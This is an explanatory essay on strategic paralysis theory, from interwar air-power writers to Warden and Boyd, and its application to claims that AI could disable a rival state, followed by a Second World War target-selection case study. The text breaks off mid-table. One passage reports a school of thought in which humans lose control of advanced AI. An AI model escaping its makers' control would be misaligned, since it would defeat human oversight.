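# Claims that AI can paralyze a rival state, and the record of earlier promises

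## What strategic paralysis means and who first promised it

Strategic paralysis means defeating a state by making it unable to act. The attacker disables a few vital parts of the country, such as its leaders, communications or power stations, instead of destroying its armed forces one by one. Sun Tzu had a related idea when he praised commanders who make armies helpless without fighting, but strategic paralysis became a program only after the First World War, when theorists of the new air forces promised that bombers could achieve it. Later theorists have made the same promise for newer weapons, and some writers now make it for artificial intelligence.

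Fadok (1995) developed a careful definition of strategic paralysis in *John Boyd and John Warden*, written while he was a major at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Airpower Studies. He started from the German historian Hans Delbrück's division of strategies into two kinds. A commander who pursues annihilation seeks to destroy the enemy's forces in a decisive battle. A commander who pursues attrition exhausts those forces, switching between battle and maneuver depending on circumstances, until the enemy loses the will to fight. Fadok treated paralysis as a third kind. Like annihilation, it aims at a quick decision, but the attacker goes around the enemy's forces and hits whatever supplies and directs them. The attacker tries to disable the enemy with as little force and killing as possible, though people still die.

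The borders between these strategies are less clear than this suggests. Clausewitz, whom many readers see as the leading advocate of annihilation, defined destroying an army as putting it in a condition in which it can no longer fight, and a paralyzed army would meet that definition. Another Air Force major, Jason Barlow, thought that the difference between paralysis and annihilation lay in the available technology and had little to do with the attacker's intentions. Still, there is a practical difference, because a paralyzed enemy keeps most of its soldiers and weapons, and the attacker faces them again if the paralysis wears off.

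### Target, mechanism, result

Writers on paralysis tend to specify what to bomb but are vague about what happens next. Robert Pape, a political scientist who taught at Fadok's school in the early 1990s, devised a simple scheme that shows this gap by splitting every theory of air attack into a target, a mechanism and a result. The attacker strikes the target, the strike sets off some process, and that process makes the enemy do what the attacker wants. Ehrhard (1995) recounts in *Making the Connection* that Pape wanted officers to stop fixating on the target list and think about the mechanism.

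A plan to bomb power stations so that a government will ask for terms needs a mechanism that links the damage to the request. Factories might stop, leaving the army without shells. Freezing citizens might turn on their rulers, generals might lose contact with their troops, or the rulers might decide that the war is not worth the cost of rebuilding. Each mechanism can fail for its own reasons. A country with full ammunition depots, a population too frightened to revolt and buried telephone cables might withstand the first three.

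Pape also sorted the mechanisms into four families:

- **Punishment** hurts civilians until they, or a government that fears them, want the war to end.
- **Risk** raises the damage gradually, so that fear of what comes next does the work.
- **Decapitation** removes leaders or cuts them off.
- **Denial** defeats the enemy's military strategy, so that fighting on becomes pointless.

Pape had a position in this debate. In *Hammer and Anvil*, he looks back on a study of 40 strategic air campaigns that led him to conclude that denial is what usually works, mostly through attacks on armies in the field. According to War on the Rocks, later scholars found his four families too mechanistic. His three-part scheme does not depend on either point and is useful for reading the theories that follow.

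### From Fuller to the industrial web

J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart were British veterans of the First World War who wanted to avoid another war like it. Fuller compared an army to a body whose strength lies in its organization. The brain controls that organization, so an attacker who paralyzes the brain stops the body. He preferred a single shot through the head to slow bleeding from many small wounds, and his Plan 1919 was perhaps the first modern operational plan based on this idea. It targeted the enemy's command because Fuller believed that troops without direction cease to be an army.

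Liddell Hart applied the idea to whole countries. In his 1925 book *Paris*, named after the archer who killed Achilles with an arrow in the heel, he argued that a swift and heavy enough air attack could paralyze the "nerve system" of a country weaker in the air within hours, or at most days. He thought paralysis worked psychologically at every level of war. An unnerved soldier spreads panic, a shaken commander can make all his troops ineffective, and a government under enough pressure may stop using resources it still has.

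Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, had a cruder version. He believed that the collapse of civilian morale had decided the First World War, though the battles appeared to have done so. *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution* (Riggins, 1995) quotes him making this argument in 1927. Douhet therefore wanted bombers to attack cities with explosives, incendiaries and chemical weapons until the population could bear no more and forced its government to stop fighting.

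The American general William Mitchell agreed that the enemy's main army was a false objective, but he wanted to hit "vital centers" such as industry and transport. His colleague Edgar Gorrell compared an army to the point of a drill and the economy behind it to the shank. Once the shank breaks, the point is useless however sharp it is. In this early form, the mechanism was mostly physical. The army would stop because its supplies stopped, even if nobody panicked.

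During the 1930s the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, developed these ideas into the theory of the industrial web. The school never set the theory down in one document, so West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, pieced it together from lecture notes, course texts and instructors' records. One instructor, Muir Fairchild, taught in 1939 that a modern economy depends on each of its elements continuing to work, so destroying the right few would bring the rest to a halt. Economists and statisticians had to identify those few in peacetime.

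Fairchild's evidence that such a society was fragile came from the United States in the First World War. The country had only sped up its factories, and none of them were bombed, yet it suffered shortages, jammed transport, labor unrest and sinking morale. The instructors supposed that an enemy under bombardment would fare much worse. The evidence is thin and hard to reconcile with Fairchild's conclusion, because the United States got through those troubles and kept fighting.

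The school gave two reasons why the enemy would stop fighting. Life would become so hard that the public would demand peace, and the army would run out of the means to fight. Most of the faculty rejected the direct attacks on civilians that Douhet favored, as both repugnant and inefficient, and relied on economic hardship to make the public demand peace. Having two mechanisms makes a theory harder to refute, since an advocate can always point to whichever one has not yet failed. In August 1941 former instructors from the school wrote the theory into AWPD-1, the plan on which the American bombing of Germany was based.

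### Boyd and the enemy's mind

John Boyd's idea of paralysis came from his experience as a fighter pilot. He flew the F-86 in the Korean War against the Soviet-built MiG-15. The MiG was the better aircraft in many respects, but the F-86 had the great advantage of switching more quickly from one maneuver to the next. By the time a MiG pilot had responded to one turn, the American was already in another, and the response no longer worked. After retiring from the Air Force, Boyd spent a decade generalizing this experience into a theory of all conflict, which he presented in briefings but never published as a book.

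John Boyd's theory centers on the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that every person and organization goes through. Orienting matters most, because it is where people build the mental picture they use to interpret what they observe. A side that goes through the cycle faster and more accurately keeps changing the situation before the other side has understood it. The slower side then reacts to circumstances that have already passed, its reactions make its position worse, and confusion turns into panic. Boyd wanted to break the connections that hold an enemy together, such as trust, shared understanding and communication, more than he wanted to destroy the things they connect. The enemy stops because its commanders can no longer make sense of events and so lose both the ability and the will to resist.

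Boyd deliberately offered almost no guidance on what to bomb, because he thought any fixed recipe makes its user predictable. Fadok's sharper objection was that Boyd assumed the enemy would care about tempo. A weaker side can refuse to fight quickly. Mao Zedong planned this against Japan in 1938, when he proposed to survive the early defeats and prolong the war until Japan's advantages had worn away. The objection applies to every theory that rests on speed, because an attacker can act hours faster in every exchange and still lose a war that the defender prolongs for years.

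### Warden, parallel attack and effects

John Warden, also an Air Force colonel, wanted something that a planner could use. In 1988 he drew the enemy state as five concentric rings, with the most important in the middle:

1. leadership
2. organic essentials, above all electricity and oil products
3. infrastructure, meaning transport and most industry
4. population
5. fielded military forces

Warden's *The Enemy as a System* (1995) puts the leadership ring first because only leaders can make concessions. He thought attackers could rarely kill or capture leaders any more, so planners would normally have to strike several inner rings together and put indirect pressure on the leaders. He counted only one or two leaders and a few dozen organic essentials as targets, compared with very many roads, bridges and people. Once the inner rings were broken, he wrote, the army would be a "useless appendage."

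Warden gave several reasons why damage to the essentials might bring concessions: the whole system could collapse, the state could become physically unable to fight, or the domestic cost could grow too high for the rulers. Where the rulers refused to see reason, the attacker could still make them harmless by wrecking enough of the outer rings. That last case is what he called strategic paralysis. He wrote the reasoning as a formula:

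physical strength × morale = outcome

If an enemy's physical strength falls to zero, the product of strength and morale is zero, so morale no longer matters. But an enemy with a fifth of its physical strength left still fights twice as well if its morale doubles, so morale stops mattering only after near-total destruction. Fadok pointed out that Warden himself had called such destruction rare, difficult and usually unhelpful.

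The theory depends most on parallel attack, which means striking many vital targets at nearly the same time. In older campaigns bombers hit targets one after another, and the enemy used the intervals to repair, disperse and adapt. Warden argued that the larger the share of targets an attacker hits in one blow, the closer the enemy comes to being unable to respond. He even said that action and reaction in war belonged to an age of serial attacks and inaccurate weapons. Fadok doubted that any real war would be free of action and reaction. Warden allowed one exception, when a whole people rises against an invader so terrible that surrender offers no hope.

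David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, explained parallel attack by comparing it to an electrical circuit. In a series circuit the current must pass through each bulb before it reaches the next, while in a parallel circuit all the bulbs light at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects* describes this comparison and his broader idea of effects-based operations, in which planners start with the effect they want on an enemy system and work back to the targets. Under the traditional approach, which required destroying each target, the F-117 stealth bomber force would have attacked two targets on the first day. Because planners instead required only that each site stop working for a certain time, the same aircraft attacked 76.

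Deptula aimed to stop systems from working, whether or not the buildings were destroyed, and he expected an enemy who had lost control of enough systems to give in. But if an attacker only switches systems off, the enemy may be able to restore them.

In 1996, Harlan Ullman and James Wade gave this line of thought its best-known slogan, "shock and awe." They proposed strikes so sudden and overwhelming that the enemy's leaders would see resistance as futile. The physical targets are nearly the same as Warden's, but the mechanism is closer to Liddell Hart's because it depends on what leaders perceive. The United States tried this at the start of the 2003 war against Iraq, but according to Pape, three days of strikes failed to produce a surrender.

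Over these eighty years, the target moved from the economy to the command system. Fadok called this a shift from economic warfare to control warfare, and he expected the target to move next to the links between units, as organizations replaced hierarchies with networks. If he was right about the networks, a central leadership becomes a poorer target as its state disperses decision-making. Pietrucha (2015), in *The Five-Ring Circus*, thought this was already true, because even dictatorships have to disperse control to function. He also found no case in which American airpower had won the way Warden described.

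### The five steps

Pape's scheme has gaps of its own. Ehrhard complained that it often squeezed the mechanism into a word or two, and that it left out both the enemy's strategy and the attacker's assumptions about his own weapons. Those assumptions did a lot of the work. Douhet took for granted that nobody could shoot down his battle planes, the Tactical School trusted in accurate bombers that could defend themselves, and Warden relied on stealth and precision. A more demanding test breaks the path from target to result into the separate things that have to go right:

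1. The attacker identifies the right parts, the ones whose loss would really disable the state.
2. The attacker strikes them faster than the enemy can react, by moving, hiding or hitting back.
3. Leaders and communications fail, so that nobody can direct a response.
4. The damage outlasts repair.
5. The enemy gives in, or cannot retaliate.

The attacker largely controls the first two steps, and better sensors, weapons or software mainly help with these. The other three depend at least as much on the enemy. The industrial-web planners would have worded the third differently, because they focused on the economy and Warden on the command system, but they too needed the state to lose its ability to organize a response. The fifth step does not automatically follow from the others, though it is easy to assume that it does. A state can lose its ruler, telephones and electricity without surrendering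 or disarming, and an article in Military Strategy Magazine distinguishes removing a leader from removing a regime.

A promise of paralysis needs all five steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of each:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If an attacker has an 80% chance of success at each of the five steps, and success at one step does not change the odds at another, then P, the chance that all five succeed, is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The attacker would need about 87% at each step for even odds overall, and about 98% for a 90% chance.

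The formula also limits how much a breakthrough at one step can do. If the second step rises from 80% to 99%, so that the attacker almost always strikes in time, and the others stay the same, the total rises only from 33% to 41%. A single weak step lowers the total disproportionately, since four steps at 95% and one at 40% also give 33%.

In practice the steps are probably not independent. If each has an 80% chance of success on its own, the chance that all five succeed could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if an attacker who succeeds at one step always succeeds at the rest. It is zero if no two steps ever fail together, because the five 20% chances of failure then add up to 100%.

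Some of the likely connections help the attacker. Good intelligence about a country improves the choice of targets and shows how quickly engineers could repair them. A brittle state may fail in several ways together. Striking many targets at once leaves fewer people and spare parts for each repair, which is the core of Warden's case for parallel attack.

Warden's claim that only the leadership can make concessions creates at least one problem for his argument. An attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off achieves the third step but may prevent the fifth, because it can leave nobody with the authority to surrender or the means to tell the army that the war is over.

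## What is claimed for AI

Writers on AI rarely go through these five steps. They usually make one of three broader claims, which people tend to conflate in public debate. The speed claim is that commanders who use AI can decide faster than the enemy can react. The lead claim is that the country with the most advanced AI will soon have weapons decades ahead of its rivals'. The weapon claim is that AI could produce a weapon, such as a cyberattack on a whole country's infrastructure, that disables a state in one attack. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, armies already use software that proposes targets within seconds, which is relevant to the speed claim, but the lead claim concerns AI that nobody has built yet.

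### Deciding faster than the enemy

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force on January 9, 2026. In the strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted that day, he described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins," by which he mostly meant speed of adoption. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that could waive internal rules that cause delays. Developers would collect feedback from troops within days and send out updates faster than the enemy could adapt. Hegseth wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the danger of "imperfect alignment," meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their users intend.

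Two of his projects apply the idea to fighting. One would use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to help run battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. The other aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons in hours instead of years. The Department of War's announcement of the strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promised "decision superiority."

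Hegseth and his officials did not promise to paralyze anyone, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, came closer during the war against Iran. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he said in a March video that AI tools sift through vast amounts of data so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react." He said that work that had taken hours or days now took seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Cooper did not name the tools, but American forces were reportedly using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps find, rank and assign targets, along with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

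Cooper's reasoning is close to Boyd's, but AI mainly shortens the information-handling parts of the OODA loop. Suppose a staff needs ten hours to find, check and approve a target, and an aircraft needs two more to reach it. Software that cuts the ten hours to a minute makes the whole cycle about six times faster. Further improvements to the software gain almost nothing, because the flight still takes two hours.

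Cooper wrote in his May statement to the Senate, *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (2026), that more than 2,000 strikes on Iran's command and control had created "leadership vacuums, paralysis, and internal confusion." He credited the strikes and never mentioned AI. He cannot have meant that the Iranian state was unable to act, because he also accused it of still trying to extort global commerce and threaten merchant sailors, and he expected it to rebuild as fast as it could. The claim that AI paralyzed Iran depends on combining this testimony with his March remarks, which Cooper did not do himself.

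The tools have kept developing since. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described a system built on AI agents and noted continuing concerns about how much power such agents should have. In November, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) still described huge promise for the American services but reported that early results had in some cases fallen short of the hype. The speed claim therefore rests on a real but uneven capability.

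### A lead of one to three years

The main claim depends on superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks." People who expect it soon often add that the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI first takes over AI research, which accelerates the leader's progress and turns a small gap into one that nobody can close. The leader then uses that AI to design and mass-produce new weapons that can disable every rival's defenses at little cost.

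The argument also has an unstated assumption that the leader keeps control of its AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a second group that agrees about the pace of progress but expects humans to lose control of AI, so that nobody wins the race. A third group expects AI to replace much human work but never to produce military technology that lets one country prevail over all the others. The three groups disagree about facts, mainly how fast AI will improve once it does its own research and whether its makers can control it.

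Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim that a lead in AI could be militarily decisive in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition fought Iraq, which then had the world's fourth-largest army. The two sides were similar in size, but the coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, a technological lead he put at 20 to 30 years. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's was.

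The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose that the leader's military technology advances *s* times faster than normal, while the rival, still without superintelligence, advances at the normal pace. After *L* years the gap is:

technological gap = (*s* − 1) × *L*

A century of progress in a decade means *s* = 10, so a three-year lead produces a gap of 27 years, which fits the Gulf War. A two-year lead gives 18 years, slightly too few. A one-year lead gives only nine, and the leader would have to advance more than 20 times faster than normal to reach the Gulf War gap. Aschenbrenner said less than a decade, so his speed-up is somewhat higher than ten, but the low end of his range still requires a much faster pace than the high end.

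The formula measures only inventions, but an army needs weapons in the hands of trained people. The coalition had spent years building and practicing with the equipment it used in 1991. Aschenbrenner anticipated this problem and expected robots to automate physical labor as well, so that factories could multiply and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The lead claim therefore requires a breakthrough in robotics and manufacturing as well as in AI, and he conceded that "many frictions" could slow things down.

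In the Gulf War, the coalition destroyed an army in the field but Saddam Hussein's government survived, so the war is also not an example of paralysis. Aschenbrenner went beyond this comparison when he wrote that a lead of only months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down older militaries and small drone swarms could threaten every opposing leader with instant death. He also thought it likely that the country in the lead could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them. For these claims of paralysis, he offers a list of conceivable technologies. The Gulf War supports only the more modest claim that a large technological lead wins battles.

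Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view of the military balance but draws a more defensive conclusion. He imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," with perhaps ten million of them working on strategy, ten million on making drones and ten million on weapons research. His June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a nation facing a rival three years behind in AI to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Those two forces are roughly 500 years apart, so by the formula above the comparison implies a speed-up of more than 150, against Aschenbrenner's ten or so. Amodei surely did not mean it as a measurement, but the two writers seem to agree and their figures still differ by more than a factor of ten, which shows how loosely people use such comparisons.

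In January 2026 Amodei answered two objections in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The first is that defenses will improve along with attacks, as drones counter drones and better security counters hacking. He replied that only a country with comparably powerful AI could build such defenses, and that the leader might pull further ahead because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He was less sure about the second objection, that nuclear weapons will deter any attacker. He thought powerful AI might find ways around the nuclear deterrent. He allowed that these might prove infeasible, but considered the stakes too high to rely on that.

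He concluded that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily and deny China advanced chips. He wants a coalition strong enough to defend itself and contain autocracies, but he does not propose a disabling strike. In 2024 he had hoped for an "eternal 1991," referring to the democracies' position at the end of the Cold War, not to the Gulf War. His company has a stake in the argument, since it supplies AI to American defense and intelligence agencies and competes with Chinese developers. By March 2026 it was suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the terms of military use of its models.

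The first step in the chain has begun. Amodei wrote in June that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, and that four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. But writing code is only part of AI research, and the Gulf War comparison requires weapons to advance about ten times as fast.

### A single disabling weapon

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They use the word "superweapon" for a breakthrough that gives one state a decisive edge, and distinguish two degrees of it. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but would leave nuclear deterrence in place, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and control its rivals' fate.

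The leading example of a subnuclear superweapon in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could "suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure." The paper also mentions more advanced drones and exotic devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. As ways to gain a strategic monopoly, it suggests sensors that could find submarines or mobile missile launchers, a missile defense that stops any counterattack, and weapons that nobody can yet foresee.

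Hendrycks and colleagues present all this as possibilities. They do not explain how the cyberweapon would get into thousands of separate power, water and telephone systems, how long the damage would last, or how likely any of it is. They also define the weapon as subnuclear, and a state that loses its electricity to such a weapon keeps its nuclear forces. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the weapon would therefore fail at the fifth step unless the victim chose not to retaliate.

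*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because Spanish steel and horses did not bring down the Aztec state alone. Hernán Cortés fought alongside many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the defending population.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the prospect of such weapons is so threatening that rivals would sabotage any state that seemed about to obtain one. They do not recommend the weapons, but want states to rely on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Their argument for sabotage partly resembles the industrial web theory, because they think an attacker could stop a whole national AI program by disabling relatively few datacenters.

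The closest existing capability is AI that finds flaws in software. Amodei said that Claude Mythos Preview, a model his company announced in 2026, proved that AI models are now strategically important tools, because it showed that they could help attackers disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. Being able to break into many systems is still some way from being able to destroy most of a country's infrastructure at once and keep it from recovering.

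### China's "intelligentized" war

Chinese military writers have a theory that combines all of this with older ideas about paralysis. According to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), China's National Defense University made "intelligentized warfare" the dominant model of future conflict in the 2020 edition of its textbook *Science of Military Strategy*. The previous model, which had guided the People's Liberation Army since the 1990s, centered on information networks. The new one adds AI and autonomous weapons and treats operations against the enemy's thinking as a central part of war.

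The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, points out that the Chinese government has not officially defined intelligentized war. Several Chinese researchers describe it as an integrated campaign on land, at sea, in the air, in space, across electronic and computer networks, and in the "cognitive" domain of perception and decision. Some say its core is direct control of the enemy's will. Chinese strategists also expect future wars to be contests between whole systems, in which each side tries to paralyze the other's command centers, logistics hubs and strike forces. This is the closest of the AI theories to Warden's, and the cognitive part goes back to the psychological paralysis that Liddell Hart wrote about in 1925.

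Senior officers take the subject seriously. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large computer wargaming system, co-wrote *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* with Rong Ming for the army's official newspaper. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work humans do. Another military author, Chai Shan, wrote in the same newspaper that the future of air warfare is "inevitably intelligentized" (The Washington Times, 2026).

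Chinese writers also disagree with one another. Wang Ronghui, a scholar formerly associated with the army's academy of armored forces engineering, argues that cooperation between people and machines makes fighting more efficient but that winning takes human initiative and creativity. His view appears in the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026). Doctrine is also weak evidence of what an army can do. An analysis in War on the Rocks leaves open whether China has built AI into its planning deeply enough to speed up its own decisions or take control of an enemy's, and cites American and Taiwanese assessments that the army is still experimenting.

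### Those who think it is too early to tell

In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which takes no side. The paper started from a series of interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would change the balance between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, said decision-makers are torn between people who tell them AI will end the human race and people who tell them it cannot add four-digit numbers.

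Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought that AI's effect on the military would depend mostly on how well the military absorbs the technology. If he is right, a lead in developing AI is the wrong measure of military advantage. A country that is two years ahead in AI but takes five years to retrain its forces could fall behind a rival that has less advanced AI but puts it to better use in the field.

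Pruet and colleagues think much depends on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or abruptly as computing power grows. If they arrive gradually, a country slightly behind is only slightly weaker. If they arrive abruptly, the first country to cross a threshold might gain a decisive advantage from a small lead. An intermediate case is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as hacking, and ordinary in the rest.

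Planning is their example of how a small improvement could matter a great deal. Some moves in war look attractive until the harm they do appears many decisions later. Suppose the harm appears at the twelfth decision. A staff that can reliably look ten decisions ahead will fall into this trap, just like one that can look only five ahead, while a system that can look twelve ahead will avoid it. The side that sees further can also set traps that the other cannot detect. This gives the claim about speed a stronger basis, because an advantage from better decisions would remain even in a slow war.

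They also found that experts disagree widely about whether AI will speed up science at all. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, the tenfold rate that Aschenbrenner's argument needs. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would lead scientists to keep those theories longer. When Pruet and colleagues wrote, they still considered it an open question whether AI could make truly novel discoveries. By June, Amodei was reporting gains in mathematics, physics and biology similar to those in writing code. However, a computer can check a program or a formal proof quickly, while engineers have to build a new submarine detector and test it at sea, so success in coding and mathematics is weaker evidence of how quickly AI could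 produce weapons.

### The claims in testable form

Testing any of these claims requires knowing what the attacker would disable, for how long, in what kind of country and with what AI. Proponents often leave at least one of these unspecified, most often the duration.

| Claim | What the attacker disables | For how long | Against what rival | AI it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (Department of War, DefenseScoop on Cooper) | The enemy's ability to respond in time | Not stated; presumably while the attacker stays faster | Any slower enemy; Cooper spoke of Iran, which has no nuclear weapons | Software that sorts data and suggests targets in seconds; in use now |
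| Lead, as a means of dominance (Aschenbrenner) | The rival's armed forces, including its nuclear weapons | As long as the lead lasts | Any state one to three years behind, including China | Superintelligence and highly automated factories; neither exists yet |
| Lead, as a means of containment (Amodei) | Autocracies' ability to attack or dominate others | As long as democracies stay ahead | Autocracies about three years behind | A "country of geniuses," which he thinks likely if current trends last another year or two |
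| Single weapon (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Critical infrastructure, but not nuclear forces | Not stated | Any state, though a nuclear-armed one could still retaliate | AI that can break into and destroy most vital systems at once; nobody has shown this |
| Intelligentized war (Mayer, Hudson Institute) | Command, logistics and strike forces, and the enemy's will | Not stated | A technologically advanced military | AI throughout the armed forces, including tools to shape enemy decisions; partly experimental |

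## Choosing targets whose loss would disable a country

All of these claims assume that the attacker knows which parts of a country matter most. Identifying those parts is the first of the five steps, and AI seems well suited to it because it involves collecting information and reasoning about it. Planners have tried to do this systematically since the 1930s. The American bombing of Germany is the best case to examine because investigators later compared the planners' reasoning with Germany's own records.

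### How planners look for a vital target

The basic method has three stages:

1. Planners list the parts of the enemy system, such as factories, power stations, railway yards and headquarters.
2. They map which parts depend on which others. A tank factory needs engines, an engine factory needs bearings, and both need electricity.
3. They search the map for a part that many others need and that nothing can replace. The best candidates come from a few large plants that would be hard to rebuild.

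The 1941 plan, AWPD-1, listed 154 targets chosen this way. According to West, it gave priority to electric power, transport and oil. By the spring of 1943 the Committee of Operations Analysts, a group of civilian experts, had reexamined the German economy using data from American and British agencies and listed 19 groups of targets suitable for air attack. American and British officers cut the list to six: submarine yards and bases, aircraft, ball bearings, oil, synthetic rubber and tires, and military vehicles. They left out electric power and transport.

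General Ira Eaker, who commanded the American bombers in Britain, presented the result to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff on April 29, 1943. *The Foundations of US Air Doctrine* (Watts, 1984) reprints the minutes. Eaker's planners had found that in twelve earlier raids about 100 bombers were enough to wreck a circle 1,000 feet in radius. They counted the circles needed to cover each of 76 targets, multiplied by 100, and from that worked out that they needed 2,702 heavy bombers by the end of March 1944.

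The analysts wrote that destroying about 60 targets, and keeping them out of action, "might paralyze the Western Axis war effort." Eaker dropped this caution in his presentation, saying that destroying the chosen targets "will" fatally weaken Germany's capacity to resist.

### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

Ball bearings let shafts and axles turn with little friction, so nearly every engine, vehicle and gun needs them. Plants around one Bavarian town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's. Eaker told the Joint Chiefs that his chosen targets made 76% of the country's bearings, and that losing them would have "immediate and critical repercussions" on the production of tanks, aircraft and artillery.

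Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints the official summary of the American raids on Schweinfurt. On August 17, 1943, 200 B-17 bombers attacked the city, and 36 were lost. Bearing production there fell to 35% of its earlier level in September. On October 14, 228 bombers attacked again, beyond the range of their fighter escort. The Americans lost 62, and 138 more were damaged, so only 28 came through intact. At that rate of loss, a force shrinks to about 53% of its size after two raids and 39% after three. American commanders suspended deep raids without escort and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

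The Germans put one official in charge of bearings, with first claim on workers and materials, and began to disperse the industry. The raids had damaged buildings much more than machine tools. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production."

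So where did the reasoning go wrong? The planners were right that weapons need bearings, and right that a few plants made most of them. But a tank factory needs bearings, not bearings made this month at Schweinfurt. If it can get them from a warehouse, a foreign supplier or a redesign, the loss of the plant may not reach the front for a long time. A simple formula shows how long:

months until shortage = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly output that remains)

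Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings and lost 65% of its production, so national output fell by about a third if the other plants held steady. If Germany had three months' normal use in stock, the shortage would begin after about nine months. If engineers also cut the need for bearings by 15%, it would begin after about 17 months. The three months and the 15% are invented, but analysts need the real figures for stock and possible savings before they can call a target vital, and an enemy does not publish them.

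Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008) describes two terms used by the economists who advised the air forces. "Depth" was the time before the enemy's army felt a shortage, and "cushion" was the enemy's capacity to absorb losses. The economists had the right concepts in 1943, but they badly underestimated both.

Eaker had predicted immediate effects, but Germany went through months with far fewer new bearings without any effect that investigators could find. The raids still do not prove that bearings could never have been vital. The bombers dropped about 12,000 tons on Schweinfurt in the whole series, half a percent of the tonnage in the European air war, and the four-month gap between raids gave the Germans time to recover.

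### How the Survey worked

Much of what is known about choosing targets comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. The US secretary of war set it up in November 1944 on President Roosevelt's instructions, with places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its chairman, Franklin D'Olier, ran the Prudential insurance company. The organizers wanted people with no stake in air power, and one of them told the financier Paul Nitze that he was looking for people who knew nothing about it. Nitze joined, as did the economist John Kenneth Galbraith.

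Survey teams followed close behind the advancing armies because records disappeared quickly. Four team members died. At each factory the teams looked for the managers, photographed the damage and went through the accounts. They found government papers in private houses, barns and caves, once in a hen house and twice in coffins. They interviewed thousands of Germans. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Nitze, Galbraith and others questioned Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, for ten days, and he gave them the keys and combination to a safe in Munich that held his reports to Hitler.

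The Survey's investigators could compare what planners had expected a raid to do with what the plant's own records showed. Few later wars have produced evidence as good. However, the teams could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory. Speer was a prisoner with good reason to please his questioners, although the documents provided some check on what he said. The Survey also concentrated on the effects of bombing and paid little attention to why commanders had made their decisions.

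The main surprise was how much slack Germany had. Many factories worked a single shift, industry had more plant and machinery than it used, and civilians had well-stocked homes. The Tactical School's instructors had counted on a strained economy, but Germany had not yet fully mobilized for war.

### The power stations that nobody bombed

The Survey's finding on electricity supports the opposite view. Apart from isolated raids, the Allies never attacked the German power system. They debated doing so at length and decided against it, partly because they believed the grid was so well connected that engineers could replace losses in one region with power from another.

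The investigators concluded that this was wrong, because the German power supply had been precarious from the start of the war and got worse. Their evidence came from secret minutes of Germany's Central Planning Committee, whose members feared the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was, and from memoranda by the official who balanced the national load. Power stations and substations were fairly easy to damage and slow to repair.

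The Survey estimated how much generating capacity Germany would have lost:

| Stations destroyed | Share of German generating capacity lost |
|---|---|
| 5 large stations | 8% |
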